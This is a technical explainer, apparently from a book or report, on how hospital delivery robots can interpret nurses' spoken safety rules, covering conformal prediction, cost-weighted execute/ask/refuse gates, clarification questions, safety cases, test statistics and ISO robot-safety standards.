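Today the model gives 0.55 to bed 1, 0.40 to bed 2 and 0.05 to neither. Both beds pass the threshold, so the robot asks. If the model gave 0.80 to bed 1 and 0.15 to bed 2, only bed 1 would pass and the robot would act on it. With a target of 90%, $k$ is 9 and the threshold drops to 0.10, so the robot would ask even with those probabilities. A target of 95% would need a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include every answer. The hospital would need at least 19 cases to have enough scores for that target.

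The method relies on the new case coming from the same source as the nine old ones. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early robot system of this kind, in which a language model plans the robot's next step. The probability the model gives a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length, so KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The model writes four candidate actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then uses the model's probabilities for the five answer letters as a measure of the model's confidence.

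In one test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen was given instructions such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one were on the counter. With a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A method that used the same confidence scores without calibration had to ask in 81% of trials to choose correctly as often. A robot that never asked chose a correct plan in 62%. KnowNo finished the task in only 76% of trials, because its guarantee covers choosing a plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

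A task with several steps needs a different score, since each step depends on the previous ones. Ren and colleagues use the model's lowest confidence in a correct step anywhere in the sequence. With this score and a target of 75%, a robot arm sorting three toy foods planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials.

Another model, GPT-3.5, favoured the letters D and E whatever the options were. It still reached the target, with 87% of its plans correct, by asking 86% of the time.

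### ConformalNL2LTL

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to translation into temporal logic. The system builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks GPT-4o the same question ten times, merges answers that mean the same, such as "car" and "vehicle", and uses each answer's frequency as its confidence score. If more than one symbol passes the threshold, a second model, DeepSeek v3, produces its own set, and the system keeps only the symbols in both. If several remain, it asks the user. The calibration score for each sentence is the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct symbol.

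The researchers calibrated on 200 delivery instructions and tested on 20 others, and repeated this ten times. They then kept the delivery instructions for calibration and tested on unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring.

| Target | Correct on deliveries | Formulas needing the user | Needing the user without the second model | Correct on unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing the user on unfamiliar tasks |
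|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% | 84.5% | 6% |

On deliveries, the system reached its targets within sampling error, and the second model removed the need to ask the user most of the questions. Always choosing GPT-4o's most frequent symbol, without asking any questions, gave 87.4% on a similar sample.

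The results on unfamiliar tasks are more worrying, because about a fifth of the formulas were wrong but the system asked the user about only a few more of them than before. In most of the failures, the right symbol was missing from one or both models' sets. The same could happen in a hospital that calibrated its robot on delivery orders and then let nurses give it safety rules, and the low rate of questions would look like good performance.

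### What coverage promises

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set will contain the right answer in at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of cases, averaged over calibration sets and new cases drawn from the same source. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the result for months could therefore stay below the target for all that time if its calibration sample is unlucky. To guard against this, Ren and colleagues set a higher target. With 400 calibration cases, they have to aim for about 89% to be 99% confident of achieving at least 85%. Labelling 400 single-step cases took them an hour and a half.

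A method can do well on average and still do badly on one group of cases. For example, a robot could cover 99% of instructions in single-bed rooms and 60% in rooms with two beds, and still meet its overall target if most rooms have one bed.

A robot that meets a 90% target can still be wrong in more than one in ten of the actions it takes without asking. Suppose it acts without asking in 40% of cases. If all the misses, up to 10% of cases, fell in that group, up to a quarter of those actions would be wrong. A miss does less harm when the robot asks, because the nurse can see that the right bed isn't among the options.

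The guarantee fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases, as they did for the unfamiliar tasks, and a change of user can be enough to make them differ. Sundarsingh and colleagues describe an instruction to avoid a region "until" reaching a street "while" delivering a parcel. This could mean that the delivery may start at once or only after the robot reaches the street. They chose one reading as correct, so a user who meant the other would get the wrong formula even though the system was working as designed.

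KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. If a curtain hides one of two beds and the text omits it, the set can have a single member only because of that omission. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model's scores for navigation actions, so the calibration accounts for errors in reading images if such errors occur on the calibration images.

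Later tests were less favourable to KnowNo. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one clear and one ambiguous in each pair. KnowNo and two other conformal methods all had difficulty with them, and the researchers concluded that token probabilities are probably an inadequate measure of uncertainty. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small Llama models, so the result may not hold for current models.

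Conformal prediction also counts every error equally. Bumping a linen trolley and pulling out a patient's drip line both count as one miss.

### Counting the cost of each mistake

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The gate estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Unsafe instructions include those that break a safety rule and those from someone with no right to give them. Each mistake has its own cost, as follows.

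| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers reflect Derner's preferences, and a hospital would set its own. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because the person may insist. One can read this as 1 for the question plus a one-in-twenty chance that the robot later carries out the instruction, which has a penalty of 20.

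To find the expected loss of an action, the software multiplies each cost in its row by the matching probability and adds the results. It then takes the action with the lowest total. With $p$ for the four probabilities, this means that the robot executes only if

$$p_{\text{clear}} > 5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}} + 2\,p_{\text{infeasible}} + 18\,p_{\text{unsafe}}$$

and refuses only if

$$4\,p_{\text{infeasible}} + 5\,p_{\text{unsafe}} > 3$$

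If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous, the robot executes it when the probability of "clear" is above 5/6 (83%) and otherwise asks. When the alternative to "clear" is "infeasible", the robot executes above 2/3, refuses below 1/4, and asks in between. When the alternative is "unsafe", it executes only above 18/19 (95%), refuses below 2/5, and asks in between.

Suppose the nurse tells the robot to take linen down the aisle and stay clear of the bed by the window. In the first case below, one bed is plainly nearest the window. In the second, the other bed might also count as "by the window". In the third, one bed is again plainly nearest, but there is a 5% chance that the camera has missed a drip line hanging across the aisle.

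| Clear, ambiguous, infeasible, unsafe | Execute | Ask | Refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 3.89 | Execute |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.02, 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 3.65 | Ask |
| 0.90, 0.03, 0.01, 0.06 | 1.38 | 1.03 | 3.69 | Ask |

The third row is calculated from the first. There is a 95% chance that the scene is as described, in which case the first row applies, and a 5% chance that the trip is unsafe. The probability of "unsafe" is therefore 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 0.06, and the other three probabilities are multiplied by 0.95.

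With a conformal threshold of 0.10, the prediction set for the third case would contain only "clear", and the robot would drive. Minimum expected loss makes it ask, because even a 6% chance of a mistake matters when the loss is 20. If the hospital had set that loss at 10, the expected loss of executing would be 0.78 and the robot would drive under this rule too. Software such as AmbiVer, which only labels an instruction clear or ambiguous, doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

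### How CATWAY performed

CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to choose which of the four conditions applies, and once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk separately. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns these replies into probabilities. Derner then tested the fitted model, without changing it, on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. He used three small language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a reasoning step.

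The table gives the mean loss per instruction over these six configurations.

| Method | Model replies per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Ten answers with the same costs | 10 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Stated probabilities with the same costs | 1 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Conformal set | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Prompt that lists the costs | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
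| Model plans with no gate | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

On household instructions, CATWAY had significantly lower loss than the last three methods in all 18 comparisons, compared with 9 of 18 on the new robots and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. Outside household instructions, it did no better than the conformal set. The new robots' instructions were easier, which lowered every method's loss. The last three methods had seen no labelled examples, so part of CATWAY's advantage comes from its training data. After seeing test results, Derner defined the family of designs from which he selected CATWAY, although he used only calibration data to make the selection.

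CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any configuration, though its true rate could still be about 2%. The other methods rarely executed them either. Prompting for a decision led to one execution in 852 attempts, so the methods differed little in safety on these instructions. CATWAY's caution led it to ask questions about 29% of the household instructions. It executed 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

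In all these tests, the model received the scene as a written list of objects, people and rules, so the tests did not cover perception errors. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes one such error. A radio stands behind a robot's gripper, the vision-language model wrongly labels the gripper as holding a book, and the robot sets off to put the book on a shelf. A gate that received "holding a book" as a fact would approve the trip with high confidence. CATWAY also takes one description of the scene as given, so a designer would have to add the calculation behind the third case, using a measured rate of missed drip lines.

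### Ten matching answers can all be wrong

Gemma without reasoning classified 199 household instructions as "clear" ten times out of ten, but 38 of them (19%) had a different label. If a model got each answer wrong one time in five, and the errors were independent, ten wrong answers in a row would occur about once in ten million. Derner cautions that some of the labels may be debatable, but that can hardly account for the whole difference between this rate and 19%.

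As with repeated translations of a rule, the errors aren't independent, because all ten answers come from the same model given the same description. In Derner's calibration data, the ten answers were unanimous for 74% to 98% of instructions, so counting them rarely revealed any uncertainty.

Nearly unanimous counts also make calibration fragile. To avoid claiming certainty after ten matching answers, the software adds a small number $\nu$ to the count for each of the four conditions. After ten votes for "clear", the probabilities are

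$$p_{\text{clear}} = \frac{10+\nu}{10+4\nu}, \qquad p_{\text{each other}} = \frac{\nu}{10+4\nu}$$

Putting these values into the rule for executing gives $10 + \nu > 25\nu$, or $\nu < 5/12 \approx 0.417$. For Gemma without reasoning, the household data gave $\nu = 0.447$, so a robot that used only the count would have asked about every instruction, however clear. On the new robots, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" votes were right, so asking about those instructions was unnecessary. A slightly lower $\nu$ would have made the robot execute all of them.

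The separate scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk remove this switch, because two instructions that both got ten votes can still have different scores. A version with one stated set of probabilities and the same scores needed two replies to reach a mean household loss of 0.33. It executed two of the 852 unsafe attempts, too few to show that it is less safe than the full version.

### Asking a question that changes the decision

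A question is useful if the possible answers would lead the robot to do different things. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. The uncertainty over a set of candidates $C$ is its entropy,

$$H(C) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the *information gain* of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. If two books differ in colour but not in size, asking about colour removes all the uncertainty and asking about size removes none.

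Questions about some features are harder to answer than others, and people may answer the hard ones wrongly or hesitantly. The researchers showed 1,200 people pictures of objects, hid the pictures, and asked which features were the most memorable and useful. When two features separate the candidate objects equally well, their system asks about the one that people ranked higher. In tests on 120 scenes, people's answers to the first question identified the right object 88.5% of the time. The tests excluded objects that the vision-language model had failed to detect.

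Information gain can still favour the wrong question. In the earlier example with four readings, there was a 70% chance that the nurse meant bed 1 and an 80% chance that "clear" meant a distance of 1 m. Since the robot avoids touching either bed anyway, three behaviours remain, which are staying 1 m from bed 1 (56%), staying 1 m from bed 2 (24%) and only avoiding contact (20%). Asking "How far?" removes 0.72 of the 1.43 bits of entropy and asking "Which bed?" removes 0.71, so a robot using this method would ask about distance. But if the nurse answers "a metre", the robot still doesn't know which side of the aisle to use. It should instead ask which bed she meant, because it can then keep a metre from that bed and satisfy both meanings of "clear".

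The nurse should be able to answer the question at a glance, as in "Which bed should I keep away from, the one with the blue blanket, the one with the drip stand, or another?" *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) likewise prompts its model to write one concise question that lists the options. Like KnowNo's fifth option, "or another" allows for an answer that isn't listed, since the camera may have missed the right bed. Terashima and colleagues' six features cover appearance and printed text but not position, so two identical beds would need numbers, or something beside them that the nurse can see, to tell them apart.

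The question also has to address whatever caused the doubt. After a question, CATWAY chooses only between executing and refusing. Suppose the robot asks "Did you mean the bed with the blue blanket?" in the third case, and the nurse says yes. Her answer gives no information about the possible drip line, so the probabilities hardly change. Executing still has a lower expected loss than refusing (1.38 against 3.69), so the robot drives and is about as likely to hit the line as before. Asking "Is anything hanging across the aisle?" would help, and so would a second look from another angle. Liu and Yang stress that a person isn't always the best source of the missing information.

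### What a question costs

Every question delays the delivery and interrupts someone. Ivanova and colleagues cite estimates that requests for clarification make up about 4% of ordinary conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. A robot that questions 29% of its instructions, let alone 67%, asks far more often than people are used to. On a ward where it receives 40 instructions a shift, 29% comes to about 12 interruptions.

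Some questions annoy people more than others. Ivanova and colleagues expect a robot to ask about preferences, such as which mug to use, but not to ask whether it should wash vegetables for a salad. They allow more obvious questions when safety is at stake.

*PACT* (2026) combines accuracy and questions in one score:

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that never asks and is right 80% of the time scores 0.80. One that asks at every fourth step and is right 95% of the time scores only 0.95/1.25 = 0.76, although it makes a quarter as many mistakes. This scoring may be reasonable for a robot that helps with cooking, but it is a poor way to choose one that drives between patients.

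Frequent questions may also make the answers worse. A nurse who has approved ten harmless routes is likely to approve the eleventh without checking it, and the people in Siu, Leahy and Mann's study leaned towards approval even without that habit. The main experiments here can't measure this effect, because Ren and colleagues assumed a person who always answers correctly and Derner used scripted replies.

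By a rough calculation, if the set contains the right answer 95% of the time, the robot asks in 60% of cases, and people answer wrongly 5% of the time, then mistaken replies cause up to 3% of cases to fail and the success rate can drop to 92%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a study of software agents, found that well-chosen questions raised success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps on average, but it warns that real users may give noisy or incomplete answers.

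Confirming an instruction shows what the speaker wants, but not whether it is safe. In one test using Derner's scripted replies, when the robot questioned an unsafe instruction, the person confirmed it and told the robot to go ahead. CATWAY still executed none of these instructions, while the two-reply version executed one.

### While the robot waits

The robot should ask early enough to keep all its options open, because once it is between the beds, even stopping may violate one interpretation of the constraint. If nurses usually answer within 20 seconds and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, it should ask at least 10 m before the aisle, and may then lose no time.

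Until someone answers, the robot should treat every remaining interpretation of the rule as an active constraint, keep the safety filter running and continue to accept the stop command. It can carry on with work that all the interpretations allow, such as a delivery to another room. Otherwise it should wait near the entrance to the aisle, without blocking the door or the way to a bed, and use a screen or light to show that it is waiting for an answer. Staff who don't know why the robot has stopped may push it aside or restart it, and a restart could erase the rule.

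The robot must not treat silence as permission. If nobody answers within a set time, it should ask another member of staff. If that person doesn't answer either, it should give up the trip and report why, so that someone can carry the linen by hand. When an answer arrives, the robot has to check the aisle again before it moves, since a bed or a drip stand may have moved while it waited. It should store the answer with the rule, including which bed the nurse meant and when the rule ends, so that it doesn't have to ask again on the next delivery.

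## Building and judging the safety argument

Before the delivery robot drives between patients, someone at the hospital has to accept or reject it. A demonstration is not enough, because the robot can cross the room fifty times without touching anything and still be protecting the wrong bed. The reviewer needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use might be carrying linen on two named wards at up to 0.5 m/s, taking rules only from staff. Evidence from a warehouse, or from a robot moving at twice that speed, would support this safety case much less.

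### Five claims and one proof

For every rule that somebody gives the robot, the case has to support five claims.

| Claim | Meaning for the nurse's rule | Example of how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | The robot recorded her whole sentence | The recogniser cut off "by the window" |
| Translated as meant | The constraint has the distance and duration she wanted | The language model chose 0.3 m and she wanted 1 m |
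| Tied to the right thing | The zone surrounds the bed she meant | The map marks the other bed |
| Kept current | The zone stays correct until the rule ends | A restart erased the rule |
| Enforced | The robot stays out of the zone | The brakes are weaker than the filter assumes |

A proof about a safety filter covers only enforcement. It shows that if the constraint, the map and the model of the robot are right, and the robot starts in the safe set, then it stays there. Let $G$ be the event that all those conditions hold, which includes the first four claims. Then

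$$P(\text{rule broken}) = P(\text{broken}\mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{broken}\mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G) \le P(\text{not } G)$$

The proof makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second, so the chance of a broken rule can be as high as the chance that one of the conditions fails. CORE's theorem also allows for missed hazards, but it relies on a detection rate that someone has to measure.

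The experiments with CORE suggest that enforcement, the proven part, seldom causes failures. Across 240 simulated runs and 60 on a real robot, including runs of the comparison methods, Ravichandran and colleagues attributed every failure to a wrong or late rule or a misplaced region, and none to enforcement. But enforcement was fairly easy in these tests, because in their model the robot can change speed instantly and is always allowed to stand still. They acknowledge that high-speed driving would need a more detailed model.

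The reviewer should therefore identify each assumption in a proof and look for evidence of it elsewhere in the safety case. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a method that checks robot programs one at a time and then proves that combinations of them are also safe, "under stated assumptions". An assumption such as "the map shows every bed" needs separate evidence that the map is complete.

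The "kept current" claim has the least evidence of the five. LIMP assumes that nothing moves after mapping, the form in *From Words to Safety* has no field for an end time, and the update formula in Santos and colleagues' system only adds forbidden areas. A supplier may have solved these problems, but the reviewer has to ask how.

### An error budget

Suppose tests show that capture fails for 2% of rules, translation for 5% and grounding for 10%. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of stage $i$, the chance that at least one stage fails lies between two limits:

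$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one stage fails}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

The total failure rate is therefore at most 2 + 5 + 10 = 17%, no matter how the failures depend on one another. If they are independent, the rate is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 16.2%. The two figures are close here, so the reviewer loses little precision by using the sum.

The lower limit, 10%, applies if capture and translation fail only on rules that grounding also gets wrong. Failures that cluster like this usually have a common cause, such as an emergency in which alarms drown out the nurse and people block the camera. The robot would then fail more often when its rules matter most, even though a supplier might present the lower total as good news.

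Each stage's error rate also has to be measured on correct input. If the supplier tested translation on clean typed sentences, the 5% rightly excludes errors caused by bad transcripts, which the 2% already covers. The 5% may still be too low for real speech, because people phrase spoken rules less tidily than typed ones.

Now suppose the hospital sets a limit of 1% for the three stages together. Shared equally, that allows about 0.33% each. If a stage fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, the supplier needs enough trials to push this chance down to 5%:

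$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of 0.33%, $n$ is about 900 failure-free trials per stage. One failure raises the requirement to about 1,420 trials. In the worst case, three separate 95% results give only 85% confidence that all three stages are within their limits. For 95% confidence in all three at once, the supplier would need about 1,230 failure-free trials per stage.

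Testing the whole chain takes far fewer trials. To show that the total failure rate is below 1%, the supplier needs only 299 failure-free trials in which a person gives a rule and an evaluator checks the zone on the robot's map. The extra trials for testing each stage are worthwhile when something goes wrong, because they show which stage to repair. With stage tests, the supplier could also respond to a change in the speech software by repeating only that stage's tests and running a smaller number on the whole chain.

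A 1% limit isn't especially strict. If staff give the robot two safety rules per shift, it would get one wrong every 50 shifts on average.

### How much a clean record proves

CATWAY, the gate that weighs the cost of each mistake before a robot acts, executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions. With no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

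which for 142 trials is 2.1%. That is more than six times the 0.33% allowed for a stage in the example. If one unsafe instruction reached the robot each week, a rate of 2.1% would mean that it carried out about one a year.

The number of different instructions is a safer basis for the limit than the number of attempts. Derner tested six configurations on the same 142 instructions, which makes 852 attempts, and 852 independent successes would lower the limit to 0.35%. But the attempts are probably not independent, because if one language model misreads an instruction, others are likely to misread it too. Even 142 is too high if several of the instructions share a template or a scene.

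CORE prevented 28 of 30 dangerous simulated runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 20%. However, they consist of six tasks, each repeated five times in the same scene. Repetition shows how consistently CORE handles a particular row of cones, but it adds little information about other rows of cones. The usual correction for $n$ runs in groups of $m$ is

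$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are. If $\rho$ is 0, the 30 runs count in full. With a $\rho$ of 0.5 they are worth 10 independent runs, and with a $\rho$ of 1 they are worth 6. Even six successes in six independent tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%.

On the real robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 dangerous runs, which came from three tasks. The upper limit on its failure rate would be 36% if the runs were fully independent, and higher if they were not. Running thirty different tasks once each would have taken the same robot time and been much more informative. The simulated result, which Ravichandran and colleagues treat as support for their 90% guarantee, is also compatible with a system that fails in one dangerous situation out of five.

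These rates also apply only to dangerous situations, which will arise less often on a ward than they did in the tests. The hospital therefore has to multiply the failure rate by how often these situations arise, which it can learn only by observing the ward.

### Designing the tests

Testing every combination of conditions is impossible because each new factor multiplies the total. Twenty wordings of a rule, 10 speakers, 8 viewpoints and 25 room layouts give 40,000 combinations, and three noise levels raise that to 120,000. Yet each factor can matter. Derner cites a benchmark of software agents in which rewording a request without changing its meaning shifted how often the agent acted by tens of percentage points.

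A workable plan starts from one base case and changes one input at a time. For the first four factors, this takes the base case and 59 variations, and each failure can be traced to the input that changed. This plan cannot reveal errors that occur only when two unusual conditions are combined, such as an unfamiliar accent and a phrase with "unless". Covering every pair of values takes at least 500 runs, the product of the lengths of the two longest lists, and covering every combination of three values takes at least 5,000.

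For the nurse's rule, the first tests could look like this.

| Change from the base case | Correct effect |
|---|---|
| None: one bed is plainly by the window | A zone around that bed |
| The second bed also stands by the window | A question before the robot enters the aisle |
| The nurse says "Keep away from" instead of "Stay clear of" | No change |
| The nurse says "You no longer need to stay clear of the bed by the window" | The zone disappears once she has confirmed her identity |
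| A colleague speaks while an alarm sounds | No change |
| The robot enters by another door | No change |
| A porter moves the bed after the nurse has spoken | The zone follows the bed |

No one can score the last row until the hospital decides what the zone is for. The zone should follow the bed if the nurse wanted to protect the patient, but stay where it is if she was keeping the space by the window free for a procedure.

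The first two rows form a pair, and evaluators should give credit only when a robot gets both right. A robot that always drives fails the ambiguous case, and one that always asks fails the clear case, so both score zero. If the rows were scored separately, each robot would get 50%. A robot that asked at random half the time would pass a quarter of the pairs.

Evaluators should judge each run by the constraint the robot used as well as the route it took. A robot that places a zone around the wrong bed has failed, even if it happened to stay a metre from the right one. Evaluators can count missed and extra forbidden states at every stage, as described for speech errors. They should record needless questions and unnecessary detours separately, since neither is as serious as a missing restriction.

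Some tests should deliberately cause faults. In their survey *From bits to atoms*, Feng and colleagues propose measuring recovery by injecting faults and recording how often the fallback works and how long it takes. At the hospital, evaluators could cover the camera, cut the network or freeze the language model's replies while the robot is halfway down the aisle.

Constructed cases like these help find faults, but they can't give the failure rate on a ward because they were chosen to be difficult. To estimate that rate, the hospital needs a random sample of real instructions and scenes, collected while a person supervises the robot. The supplier must not tune the software on this sample. If the supplier later replaces a model, or an online service updates it without notice, the old results no longer apply to the robot. A contract could require the supplier to keep the model version fixed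 and announce every change.

### Asking people to check the rule

A supplier may answer doubts about translation by pointing out that a person approves each rule. The value of that approval depends on how often people reject wrong rules. Suppose 10% of constraints are wrong and the checker approves 70% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Among the approved constraints, the share that is wrong is

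$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.70} = 8.7\%$$

The check removes hardly any of the risk. If the checker approved only 10% of the wrong ones, the share would fall to 1.6%.

The invented 60% is not too pessimistic. In the capture-the-flag study, people usually misjudged rules that permitted a defeat. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of checking whether every permitted plan would win. A nurse who approves a rule because she can picture the robot obeying it sensibly would make the same error.

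There is little evidence for claims that formal rules are easy for people to read. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested its rules on anyone other than its authors. The rules in Siu and colleagues' own study were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and complexity within that range did not significantly affect accuracy.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method in which students work through problems instead of only reading. The title of their paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, suggests that people still found validation difficult.

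People seem to do better when they judge a single run. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students and researchers who knew temporal logic whether given traces satisfied given formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that participants were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, which concerned traces that violated the formula. Part of the advantage over the capture-the-flag study comes from the participants' training and from having two possible answers instead of three. The task itself is also easier, because a person judging one run doesn't have to imagine all the others.

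Greenman and colleagues' participants also tended to translate formulas into English correctly, but they made many mistakes translating English into formulas. Siu and colleagues' participants misjudged the consequences even though they received an English version. Understanding what a rule requires and foreseeing what a robot may do under it are evidently different skills, and reading the rule back in English helps mainly with the first.

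*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, a 2024 paper on rules for automated driving, describes a tool called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at examples generated from it, notices where they differ from what she meant, and revises the formula. The tool's developers, who have backgrounds in logic, report that it helped them correct their own formulas, but this is an account of their experience, without a comparison group.

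Examples are most useful when they distinguish between two possible rules. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents software that finds the user's intended rule by asking about such examples. For instance, a user may want a robot to pick up an object and then deliver it. The user first accepts a run in which the two events happen in that order and rejects one in which they happen at the same time. The software then looks for formulas that fit both answers but classify another run differently, and asks the user to judge that run, so the user never has to read a formula.

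If each question halves the number of candidate rules, three questions are enough to identify one rule out of eight. But if the user answers 5% of questions wrongly, there is a 14% chance of at least one mistake in three answers. The method also assumes that the user knows what she wants in every example, but a nurse may never have considered some of them.

A third way is to show the nurse the forbidden region on a map. The three formats expose different errors.

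| Format | Errors it exposes | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back: "I will keep one metre from bed 2 until the end of your shift" | Misheard words, an invented distance, a wrong end time | "Bed 2" in the wrong place on the robot's map |
| Example run: "The floor dries, someone mops again, and I go in" | Wrong order, a condition that lapses too early | Anything the chosen example doesn't involve |
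| Map with the zone and the route | The wrong bed, a zone of the wrong size, a blocked aisle | Duration, conditions, objects the camera missed |

Siu and colleagues tested formulas, English text and decision trees, but not maps or spoken read-backs, so this comparison is based on what each format displays. For the nurse's rule, a map with a one-line read-back beneath it covers the most likely errors. The cleaner's rule about the wet floor needs an example, because a map shows only one moment.

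A hospital can test its own checkers in a trial away from patients by giving them a set of rules, half of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they approve. The result replaces the invented 60% in the calculation. Siu and colleagues suggest that training people to find ways to break rules, as auditors are trained to do, may help more than training them to write rules.

### The distance a delay costs

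For a moving person, the robot's reaction time decides how far away it has to start braking. Engineers of industrial robots calculate this with a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The robot must begin to stop when the person is closer than

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ the time the system takes to react and $T_s$ the time the robot then takes to stop. $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while stopping. $C$ allows for an arm that reaches past the sensor's boundary before detection, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the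 specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, which sets the separation distance in a mandatory annex.

Suppose the hospital robot moves at 0.5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and has a laser scanner that triggers the brakes within 0.1 s. It stops in 0.5 s and 0.125 m. With 0.3 m for the last three terms,

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.3 \approx 1.4\ \text{m}$$

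CORE's vision-language model took 4.1 s on average to reply. If the robot had to wait for that reply before braking, the person could walk 1.6 × 4.1 ≈ 6.6 m during the wait. The robot would add another 2.1 m, and $S$ would grow to about 10 m. The true requirement is larger because the calculation must use the longest delay rather than the average, and an online service may have no upper limit on its delay.

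A robot with such a model in its braking loop would have to stop whenever anyone was in the room. The same delay matters much less for a wet floor, which doesn't move, if the robot sees the sign early enough. Even the scanner's 1.4 m is awkward in an aisle 1.8 m wide, where the robot would stop for every visitor on a bedside chair. ISO 10218-2 also sets requirements for limiting power and force so that contact does not injure people. A hospital robot would probably need to combine keeping its distance with limiting force, using padding and moving slowly where people are close.

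### Standards and law

The formula is a useful guide, but the standard that contains it does not cover this robot. The scope of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare of a person and service robots that the public can access. For robots on mobile platforms, it also excludes hazards from the platform's movement. A supplier who cites the standard for a ward delivery robot may have used sensible methods from it, but has not shown compliance with a standard for this use.

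The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, including its tools, task and surroundings, can be validated for work alongside people. By the same reasoning, a certificate for the delivery robot alone can't show whether it is safe in a particular aisle with particular rules.

European standards bodies adopted the text in March 2025. The British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

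ISO 13482 is closer to the hospital's case. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the reviewer should ask which edition the supplier used and whether its scope includes delivery between patients. In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the older Machinery Directive. As corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A supplier may argue that a network with fixed weights doesn't evolve, but keeping learned software out of the safety functions avoids that dispute.

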